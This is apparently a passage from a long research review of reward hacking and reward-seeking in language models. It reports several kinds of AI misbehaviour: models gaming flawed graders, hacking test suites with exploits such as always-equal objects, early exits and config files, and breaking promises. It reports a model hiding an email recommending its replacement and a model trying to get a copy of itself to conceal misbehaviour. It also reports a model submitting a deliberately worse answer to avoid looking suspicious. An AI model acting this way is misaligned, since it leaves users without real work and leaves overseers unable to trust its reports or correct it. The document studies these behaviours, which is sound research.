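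To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. The better type of probe identified around 70 per cent of squares correctly and found the approximate positions of the model and the goal. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

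That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. A wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The reconstructed grid also matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, possibly because the probe had to assign the model and the goal one square each.

A second type of decoder, used to look for plans, correctly predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time from activity recorded after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by chance. So the network contains some information about what the model is going to do, but this doesn't show that the information drives the behaviour. When the researchers replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they replaced every layer at once. Replacing one layer, at the positions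 where the probes had read the map, didn't change the moves.

A probe might also reveal that a coding model hacks sound tests because it mistakes them for flawed ones. The model's behaviour alone can't reveal this mistake.

### Gaming in eight settings

The block and grid tasks gave models no flawed grader to exploit. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings with flawed graders to study specification gaming, which here means reward hacking by a model that has finished training.

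In one setting, the model works as a customer service agent and is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that games its ratings leaves the link out more often when the customer is angry. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that shouldn't count. Three of the settings involve coding. In two of these, one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program can't pass every test.

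Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models with public weights, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average rise was 43 per cent in non-coding settings and 301 per cent in coding settings.

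Since all of these models had trained on coding problems, we would expect the larger rise there if training had rewarded similar shortcuts. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability. Because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the frontier models' training data, they can't say how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

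### More reasoning and clearer instructions

One way to test whether a model games its grader out of habit or by calculation is to vary how long it reasons. More reasoning might lead a model that games out of habit to reconsider, but it should increase gaming in a model that works out what will score well. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

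Neither explanation fully fits these results. The general rise is weak evidence against pure impulse, but extra reasoning also makes a model better at finding exploits, whatever its motives. The Claude results suggest that some gaming doesn't require written deliberation.

The researchers also tried explicitly telling models not to use the exploit. Gaming became less common in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already did little of it. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the two settings with a faulty test. Separately, the researchers gave models an acceptable alternative to gaming, such as a command for giving up on an impossible problem. This greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but for the other models it had no effect or slightly increased gaming.

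Telling a model not to cheat gives it information about what the user wants without changing how the task is scored. A model that cared only about its score would have no reason to obey, unless it took the instruction as a hint that the grader penalises the exploit. If the models didn't read it that way, the near disappearance of gaming in the sales setting suggests that most of it came from something other than pursuit of a score, perhaps uncertainty about which sales counted. The gaming that remained in the settings with a faulty test is just as hard to interpret. The models may have been trying to get a pass, or they may have had a habit of changing code until the tests stop failing.

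One of the eight settings may not be about scores. In it, a model that screens a user's email finds a message recommending that the user replace it with a better assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how much more often the model hides this message than a similar one about replacing a Slack assistant. They attribute the difference to the model caring about being rated highly. But a model that wanted to keep its influence (K in the coding example) and had no interest in ratings would also hide the first message more often.

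### Cheating on METR's tasks

Their settings are small and artificial by design, whereas METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on long software tasks meant to measure what it could do. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating:

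| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so scores evidently didn't reflect correctness on some of the tasks that mattered most for the estimate.

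The record rate of cheating shows that the model can find exploits and will use them. It doesn't show why, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the rate. Other behaviour gives a better hint. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is harder to explain as a habit of making tests pass, because it makes sense only if somebody might look. But these are isolated incidents, and METR gives few details of them. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

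### Reasoning about the grader in writing

Models that reason in text sometimes write explicitly about trying to satisfy a grader. Højmark and colleagues studied two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On tasks intended to bring out reward-seeking, 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts included text about trying to satisfy a grader, and 39 to 42 per cent included actions aimed at the grader. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

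Those tasks were chosen to provoke such behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also depend on transcript labels from a second language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and Højmark and colleagues describe those labels as noisy. GPT-5.4 mini marked an action as aimed at the grader if that aim was the main explanation for it, whether or not the tested model had mentioned a grader. The two ranges imply that at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained such an action although the tested model never stated that aim.

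When the checkpoints could run commands, they looked for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in a quarter to a third of samples from the reward-seeking tasks. This figure includes cases where a checkpoint read a grading file it came across while exploring, so it doesn't measure how often the checkpoints tried to cheat.

A model's written reason is not necessarily the cause of what it does next. The o3 checkpoints often wrote long, wandering passages about what the test was really for, with several conflicting possible answers. Højmark and colleagues conclude that they can rarely trace an action to a single line of reasoning. In one transcript, the later checkpoint wrote that it had to follow the grader's preferences to get a good score. It then wrote that the test might be about loyalty to OpenAI's leadership, and submitted code in the style the leadership preferred.

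This makes transcripts a poor guide to how a model changes during training. Searches for grading files increased between the earlier and later checkpoints, but written reasoning about graders and actions aimed at graders did not increase overall. Højmark and colleagues believe that reward-seeking rose, because their experiments on the checkpoints' beliefs suggest it did. They suspect that increased reasoning about the test obscured the rise in the transcripts, but acknowledge that the transcripts alone can't settle whether there was one.

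Written reasoning can still rule out some simple explanations. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A blind habit of maximising the score wouldn't produce that result. If the stated reason is genuine, the model gave up some of its score to get past a possible second check beyond the automatic one.

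### Awareness that models don't express

A model that never mentions a grader may still represent one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour, but considers the trend worth watching. It also looked for unspoken awareness of grading. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

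In coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, Claude Fable 5 showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes and active exploitation in 6 per cent, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's findings. The 24 per cent appears to be higher than the equivalent figure for Opus 4.8, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 is more aware of graders, because it comes from environments selected for their risk.

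Hidden awareness also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a drop in visible cheating could mean either that training had removed the motive or only that the model had become more careful. METR considers it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

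Probes can show that a model represents a grader it doesn't mention, but that representation may not affect what the model does. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that probes showed Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and that this difference grew during training. Anthropic then used steering, which alters a network's internal activity while it runs. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

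Steering intervenes inside the network, so it provides stronger evidence than observation alone that the representation affects what the model does. The probes in the grid experiment could not establish this for the decoded maps. The change in behaviour is more informative than the fall in reward, because steering that made the model worse at its tasks would also lower its reward. Anthropic's intervention did not change which behaviour scored well, so it did not test whether the model would adapt to such a change. A model that had learned "when there is a grader, take this shortcut" would also act differently once it stopped detecting the grader, but it might keep taking the shortcut after the grader began to penalise it.

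## Experiments that change the reward during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) changed the scoring rule partway through a coding model's training, without telling the model, and tracked how its submissions changed. Anthropic's steering experiment kept the scoring rule the same.

### Learning to hack a flawed test suite

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. It trained on about 3,200 programming-contest problems, and its reward was the share of tests that its program passed. The tests had three known flaws. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. It could also end the test run before the tests recorded a failure, or add a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and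 that changes how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statement, not the tests or a list of their flaws.

Beigi and colleagues used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether programs were correct. They count a submission as a hack if it scores at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and less than 10 per cent on the complete ones.

Early in training, most of the successful programs were genuine solutions. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 (a step is one update of the weights) and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent. Hacking levelled off at around 65 per cent of submissions.

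### Three abilities that appear before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same problems and finished programs, some of them hacks, to find out what the model had learned before it started hacking. They asked each checkpoint three questions about every program. Does it solve the problem? Would a limited grader, such as an incomplete test suite, accept it? Is there a specific way it could pass such a grader and still fail the task? Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 5.

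The three abilities crossed the researchers' threshold in that order: judging correctness at about step 27, predicting the grader at step 47, and reasoning about the grader's gaps at step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning that hacks made up at least 25 per cent of submissions at two checks in a row, began at about step 164.

The name "judging correctness" overstates the first ability, because the scoring instructions reward a clear verdict with reasons, whether or not the verdict is right. At step 40, after this ability had supposedly appeared, the model's reasoning still treated 82 per cent of the known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that figure was 14 per cent, and the reasoning identified the program as failing the task in 74 per cent of cases.

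The third score is harder to get by bluffing, because a high mark requires a specific mechanism. But the question introduces the idea that the grader has gaps, so a good answer shows what the model can work out when prompted, not what it was considering when it wrote its programs. This also limits what can be learned by comparing the model's answers with its written reasoning. About a third of the mechanisms in its answers never appeared in that reasoning, but the model may have known about them without writing them down, or it may have thought of them only when questioned.

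Beigi and colleagues combine the three abilities into one measure, the share of known hacks for which all three answers score at least 4. This combined score predicts later hacking well. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time but had a high combined score averaged a 37 per cent hacking rate 20 steps later. Those already hacking 15 to 30 per cent of the time, but with a low combined score, reached only 25 per cent. The combined score also tracked how often a checkpoint gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, though this is only a correlation across checkpoints.

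### Seven copies of one checkpoint

At about step 180 the model was hacking 40 per cent of the time and had a combined score of 0.74. Beigi and colleagues made seven copies of it and continued training each under a different reward.

In three of the copies, the researchers fixed two of the flaws and left a different one open in each. Sixty steps later, hacks using the remaining flaw made up 61 per cent of submissions where it was the always-equal object, 54 per cent where it was the configuration file and 49 per cent where it was the early exit. In each copy, 85 to 91 per cent of hacks used the flaw that still worked. The model's answers about that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before its hacking shifted. This order suggests that the model understood the change before acting on it, but the two curves show different quantities, and the gap between them depends partly on where the researchers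 set the thresholds.

A fourth copy trained on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, while the share of programs that passed both suites recovered towards 49 per cent. The combined score hardly moved, so the model could still explain how to hack even though it had largely stopped doing it. Ability and use also differed in a separate comparison of models. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had a higher combined score than the main model (0.82 against 0.78) but hacked less often (48 per cent against 65 per cent).

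The fifth copy also trained on the complete tests, but after 80 steps Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed tests. Sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it had taken to appear the first time.

Beigi and colleagues fixed all three flaws for the sixth copy, and its combined score ended at 0.73. They gave the seventh copy a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward, whatever it submitted. Its rate of hack-like programs dropped to between 4 and 7 per cent, and over 70 steps its combined score fell to about 0.15, roughly the level of an honest model. They conclude that any consistent reward preserves the ability to reason about the grader, even if that reward stops the model from using the ability, and that the ability decays only under an inconsistent reward.

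Random reward is not a fully neutral control, because it can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that a model samples its likeliest answers most often, so those answers also collect the most reward by chance. Random reward raised the evaluation scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is related to the model that Beigi and colleagues used, but not those of OLMo 3. The seventh copy may have lost what it had learned about how graders work, or it may have moved back towards its earlier behaviour and become worse at answering the three questions.

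### What responded to the new reward

Fixing two flaws is close to the experiment that the coding example calls for, because it changes how submissions (D) lead to scores (G) but not which submissions are correct (C). A program that returned an always-equal object was incorrect both before and after the repair, but it scored only before. After the repair, the submissions shifted to programs that still scored. The scoring rule therefore influences the decision rule, and the training process responds as an agent pursuing the score would.

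The drop in hacking under the complete tests is less informative on this point. Those tests made the score agree with correctness, so a process that pursued either the score or correctness would have changed in the same direction.

Random reward serves as the lottery in the causal test. Beigi and colleagues ran only one lottery, but a second with different odds would probably give the same result, because their training method compares each submission only with others for the same problem.

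None of this shows that a frozen checkpoint would respond to a change in the reward. If Beigi and colleagues had stopped updating the weights at step 180 and then repaired two of the flaws, the model would have kept using all three exploits, because its input contained no information about the repair. It would have done so whether it was acting from habit or cared only about its score.

A collection of habits would also produce the 85 to 91 per cent figure, even if the model didn't represent the grader. If training had given the model three separate tricks and two of them stopped earning reward, updates would weaken those two and strengthen the third.

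### The fast return of hacking

Hacking returned in 22 steps. For that to happen, the weights only had to retain something useful for hacking, and we know they did, because the model was still hacking 3 per cent of the time. The fast return therefore doesn't show that a suppressed goal came back.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, shows why that matters. In its model, each update to an action's strength is proportional to

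(how often the policy takes the action) × (how much better than average the action scores)

An action that the policy almost never takes gets almost no reinforcement, however well it would score. Take a policy that only ever hacks or works honestly, with a fixed advantage for hacking. Solving Geodesic's equation for this case, going from 0.3 per cent hacking to 25 per cent takes about ten times as long as going from 3 per cent to 25. A small leftover rate could therefore account for most of the difference between 22 steps and 164. (This is only an illustration. The training method that Beigi and colleagues used also rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which Geodesic's model leaves out.)

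The original model also had to discover the exploits and learn to write them without errors, and the copy kept that skill through 80 steps of honest training. A retained skill is a much weaker finding than a retained goal, but it may be enough to alarm someone deciding whether to trust a retrained model.

### Removing the abilities from the network

Beigi and colleagues also intervened on the finished policy. They used the network's activity just before it answered the three questions to find, for each ability, a direction corresponding to a high score. They then removed all three directions while the model ran, without retraining it. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or ones found from shuffled labels. Accuracy on coding problems with no grader involved fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Removing a direction associated with coding success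 cut it to 44 per cent.

So the directions that the model uses to answer questions about graders also contribute to its hacking, but they aren't specific to hacking. Removing them also reduced the number of honest but narrow programs, which pass the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones, and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore describe the directions as involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and don't offer their removal as a cure. A habit triggered by signs of a test suite might depend on the same directions, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses its submission by working out what would score well.

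Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, got a different result with two smaller models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, that could rewrite the function that tested them. They derived directions for three concepts from ordinary sentences unrelated to code. The direction for taking shortcuts tracked hacking closely, while those for deception and awareness of evaluation tracked it less consistently. Wu and Tang suggest that their models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. That better fits the view of hacking as a habit, at least for small models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a direction for "someone is checking this" is not the same as one for "this grader would accept that program".

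### How far the step counts carry

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one domain and planted the flaws themselves. They trained seven models, but started all the reward switches from one checkpoint of one model. Language models assigned the ability scores. This seems a minor problem, since the two judges agreed on 94 per cent of audited examples and people agreed with them on 92 per cent, but their agreement doesn't correct for what the marking scheme leaves out.

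The step numbers won't transfer to other training runs. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same starting model can begin hacking at very different times depending on the choice and order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. A model that hacks more before training can even take longer to reach the point where hacking dominates, which *SimHack* defines as half of all attempts. Beigi and colleagues' model had not reached that point by step 180.

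In Wu and Tang's experiments, when hacking started also depended partly on how much reward the models got from honest attempts. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the new checks. They went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps, got little reward, and then returned to hacking with tests that only printed a message. In separate runs, Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking began. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking.

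### When the model can see the change

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeatedly changed the scoring rule during training and told the model about each change. They built 72 simulated settings, each with a set of rules to exploit. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed a known loophole. The model proposes a strategy, and a simulator scores the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the researchers' system adds a new rule against it to the next prompt, and any later strategy that breaks the rule scores zero.

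A model with frozen weights can also read the new rules, so this design allows a comparison that Beigi and colleagues couldn't make. The table shows the share of known loopholes found in each set-up with the same number of attempts.

| Set-up | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights updated, new rules shown | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Weights frozen, new rules shown | 43% | 46% | 51% |
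| Weights frozen, no new rules | 54% | 44% | 61% |

On real regulations, training added 18 points to what the new rules alone achieved. The gap was much smaller on the two sets with planted loopholes. In the last row, the frozen model got no new rules and made all its attempts at once. With this set-up, it did better on real regulations than it had with new rules, and in the fictional worlds it also beat the trained model. The original model could probably have easily found much of what the trained model found, and the differences between the rows do not cleanly measure how well each set-up adapts to a new rule.

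Longer runs give more direct evidence of adaptation. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the settings. Many later strategies kept the same exploit and changed only enough to comply with the wording of the new rules. We would expect this from a process that follows the score regardless of the rules' purpose. But the prompt contained the scoring criteria, so a model that interpreted its task as getting a good score would behave the same way.

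Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, showed the policy the payoff itself, for instance as an account balance on a dashboard. After reinforcement learning in a simulated environment, the policy sacrificed its real task to pursue the displayed payoff, and followed the payoff wherever the researchers moved it. Models that had never seen such a display stayed honest. The policy had trained only on harmless tasks about money, but it chose unsafe actions when the displayed payoff rewarded them and returned to safe ones when the researchers hid the dashboard.

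This response seems to need no further training, so it is evidence about the policy itself. But the model could be following a simple rule, such as picking whichever option has the bigger number beside it. That rule would track the payoff anywhere, even if the model didn't represent who awards it or why. Testing whether it does requires changing what the model believes about its grader, without showing a number it could follow.

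### A toy model of how reward-seeking emerges

If habits and reward-seeking can both produce hacking, it would help to know which of them training favours. The essay *Physics of RL* treats this as a competition between two ways of approaching a task. With probability p, the model reasons about what the grader rewards and earns a on average. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task and earns b. Its expected reward is

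J = p·a + (1 − p)·b

and training shifts the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(a − b)

Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than habit, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the rate is about 0.002 when p = 0.01, compared with 0.05 when p = 0.5. Both skills improve with practice, and at p = 0.01 habit gets 99 attempts for every one that goes to reward-seeking. Habit may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still become dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster.

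A trick for one test suite may be useless on another, but skill at working out what a grader rewards might carry over. If that skill does carry over, each additional environment reinforces reward-seeking and does little for each separate habit. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that more variety is needed when reward-seeking starts out rarer. Simulations with environments of differing similarity showed the same pattern, as long as reward-seeking earned more reward on average than habit and transferred at least as well.

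On this account, the set-up used by Beigi and colleagues favored habit. An object that always compares as equal works on nearly any contest problem, so a model that has learned the trick gains little by reasoning about the grader. Changing the flaws more often would make such reasoning more useful only if the model could find out which tests it faced, because otherwise reasoning about them would be no better than guessing.

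The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at one approach does nothing for the other. A commenter added that the model should include a penalty for each skill, since reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it still depends on task-specific skill. The essay proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure the transfer, then checking whether training follows the equations.

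Geodesic's toy model suggests that starting conditions could matter as much as variety. In the model, two kinds of motivation produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so the one that is more common at the start comes to dominate. The training curves look the same whichever one dominates.

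## Experiments that change what the model believes its grader rewards

A reward-seeking model should react differently to news about its grader than a model whose habits happen to earn reward. If both learn that the grader now prefers double quotation marks, only the reward-seeking model has a reason to start using them. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment based on this idea. They changed what models believed about their grader without changing the models' tasks, and measured how far the models' behaviour shifted to match.

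### Why a notice in the prompt fails

The easiest way to inform a frozen model about its grader is to put the information in its prompt. The researchers tried this on short Python problems. In one version of the prompt, they stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. In a second version, they swapped the two preferences. The models often ignored the statement and just solved the problem, so the researchers also had to instruct them to think about each party's preferences.

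The method could detect a planted preference, since a model that researchers ordered to please one party above all others wrote code that followed that party. Both an early and a late checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training run also shifted towards the grader, but the method couldn't reliably show which shifted more. The early checkpoint shifted more when the statement came in the system or developer message, which take priority over the user's message. When it came in the user's message, the results were mixed. The early checkpoint ranked higher in two of five other prompt-based tests, the late one ranked higher in two, and they tied in one.

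Højmark and colleagues mainly blame the models' awareness of being tested. A prompt that sets the grader against OpenAI's leadership over quotation marks looks like a test, and a capable model may answer according to what it thinks the tester wants. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were fragile. With the statement in the user's message, its code favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons, but these figures fell to −9 and −5 after the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden task. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse than the early one at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to any notice.

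The researchers' argument for distrusting the prompt results is a little circular, because it rests partly on their expectation that reward-seeking would grow during training, which the prompts didn't show. They acknowledge that the results would also fit a late checkpoint that is no more reward-seeking than the early one, though they think this is less likely. GPT-5.5's reversal is a better reason for distrust because it doesn't depend on that expectation.

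### Implanting a belief with documents

Synthetic document finetuning instead trains a model further on invented documents that treat a false claim as established fact. The researchers describe a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) over ordinary loops. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study then learns to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from internet text in its original training. When it later gets a coding problem, the prompt contains nothing about what the grader rewards.

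In one document, a screencast script, an engineer tells colleagues that the graders reward comprehensions. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer. If they showed AI systems complying, the model could imitate those systems.

Besides comprehensions and loops, the documents cover the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors and continue or stop immediately. The researchers chose these features because they are matters of style with no correct answer. In the coding example, the documents change what the model believes about how a submission, D, produces a score, G, and leave correctness, C, alone.

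### Why one belief is not enough

In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preferences. When the researchers tested them on models they had trained to please a known party, the models' code changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote list comprehensions.

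Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It could make an innocent model look like a reward-seeker, because a model that cared only about its users might reasonably take the grader's preferences as evidence of what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, points out another problem: thousands of documents about comprehensions may simply bring comprehensions to mind.

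The solution is to set two authorities against each other, in a method called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy reads the reverse. A model that wants to serve its users now has no reason to follow the grader. Both copies also read about both styles, so mere familiarity should affect them equally. The researchers gave each authority about 10 million tokens of text, matched to within 500 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

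The experiments set the grader against users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because the researchers expected it to matter least. A model that reads about a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership can still assume that users agree with the grader, and one that reads about a conflict with users can still assume that the leadership does. A preference for the grader is therefore more convincing if it appears in all the pairings.

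### Measuring the gap on a broken promise

Let R be how often a model's output shows some feature f, such as comprehensions. If G is the grader and D here stands for the opposing authority, the simplest measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds:

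Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This avoids understating changes in behaviour that was already very rare or very common. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both 4 points, but the first is 1.65 in log-odds and the second only 0.16. The researchers also smooth the rates slightly, because a rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent would give an infinite result.

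The researchers used the same approach to test honesty. In one task, a model can finish its program only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
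|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, logit(0.87) is 1.90 and logit(0.09) is −2.31, so the gap is about 4.2. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it was given any documents. Being told that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behaviour little, while being told that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the lying. The obvious explanation is that the checkpoint already assumed graders reward finished tasks. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, possibly because both discussed honesty at length.

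In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this example by hand, but the difference between the two copies doesn't depend on reading transcripts. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

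### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method on cases with a known answer, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Each version learned from examples in which a model sided with that authority on workplace tasks. The researchers had rewritten the reasoning in these examples so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal.

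On short Python problems, the method identified all three models correctly. The grader-pleasing model, for example, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than in the reverse case. Across four sets of coding tasks, nearly every such difference matched the right authority. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which followed the grader's preference slightly more often than the users' on three of the four sets.

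Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, and earlier versions of the user-pleasing model tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. In direct questioning, the user-pleasing model named the authority it was trained to please 82 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the grader-pleasing model and 94 per cent for the leadership-pleasing one. Training did move the user-pleasing model towards users on all four sets of tasks.

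This is only partly convincing. On new workplace tasks, the user-pleasing model sided with its authority 72 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the other two sided with theirs, so it wasn't obviously a worse-trained model. The method seems better at showing that training has moved a model towards or away from the grader than at showing which authority the model puts first. The check was also easier than a real case because, as the researchers concede, a small amount of training on examples probably instils surface patterns and not deep preferences.

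### The trend during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style features, six pairings of the four authorities, and both directions. They measured the style of the copies' code on 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets involved a conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

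On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever of the three other authorities opposed it. The estimated probability of this growth rounded to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to whatever they had read. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and the promise task, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

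These probabilities account for the limited number of test samples, but not for variation between finetuning runs. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rate of comprehensions stayed between 82 and 86 per cent. But any two of the five runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. All the evidence of growth also comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

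The late checkpoint might have scored higher only because it used the documents more. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. But while working on the ten conflict tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11 per cent of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with 1 per cent for the early one. The researchers repeated the analysis on only those samples whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for every opponent. However, this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's samples on those ten tasks, leaving little to compare.

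Another problem, harder to dismiss, is that the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never the opposing authority's on the four sets of tasks where the researchers checked. The opposing belief is meant to stop a model from assuming that users and the grader have the same preferences, but it may not do so if the model never thinks about what users prefer. Filtering the samples doesn't solve this, because a sample passes if the model correctly recalls either side's preferences.

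Selective recall may reveal what a model cares about, though. The leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b read that EU law requires comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. When asked about EU law, it answered correctly only 27 per cent of the time, while a copy that had read only the documents about EU law always did. In some of its wrong answers, the leadership-pleasing version recalled both preferences, considered what the leadership would want it to say, and gave the leadership's preference.

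The model may also simply associate code more with graders than with executives or legislators. The researchers propose setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely linked to code, but they had not run that experiment when they published.

### Two models trained to cheat

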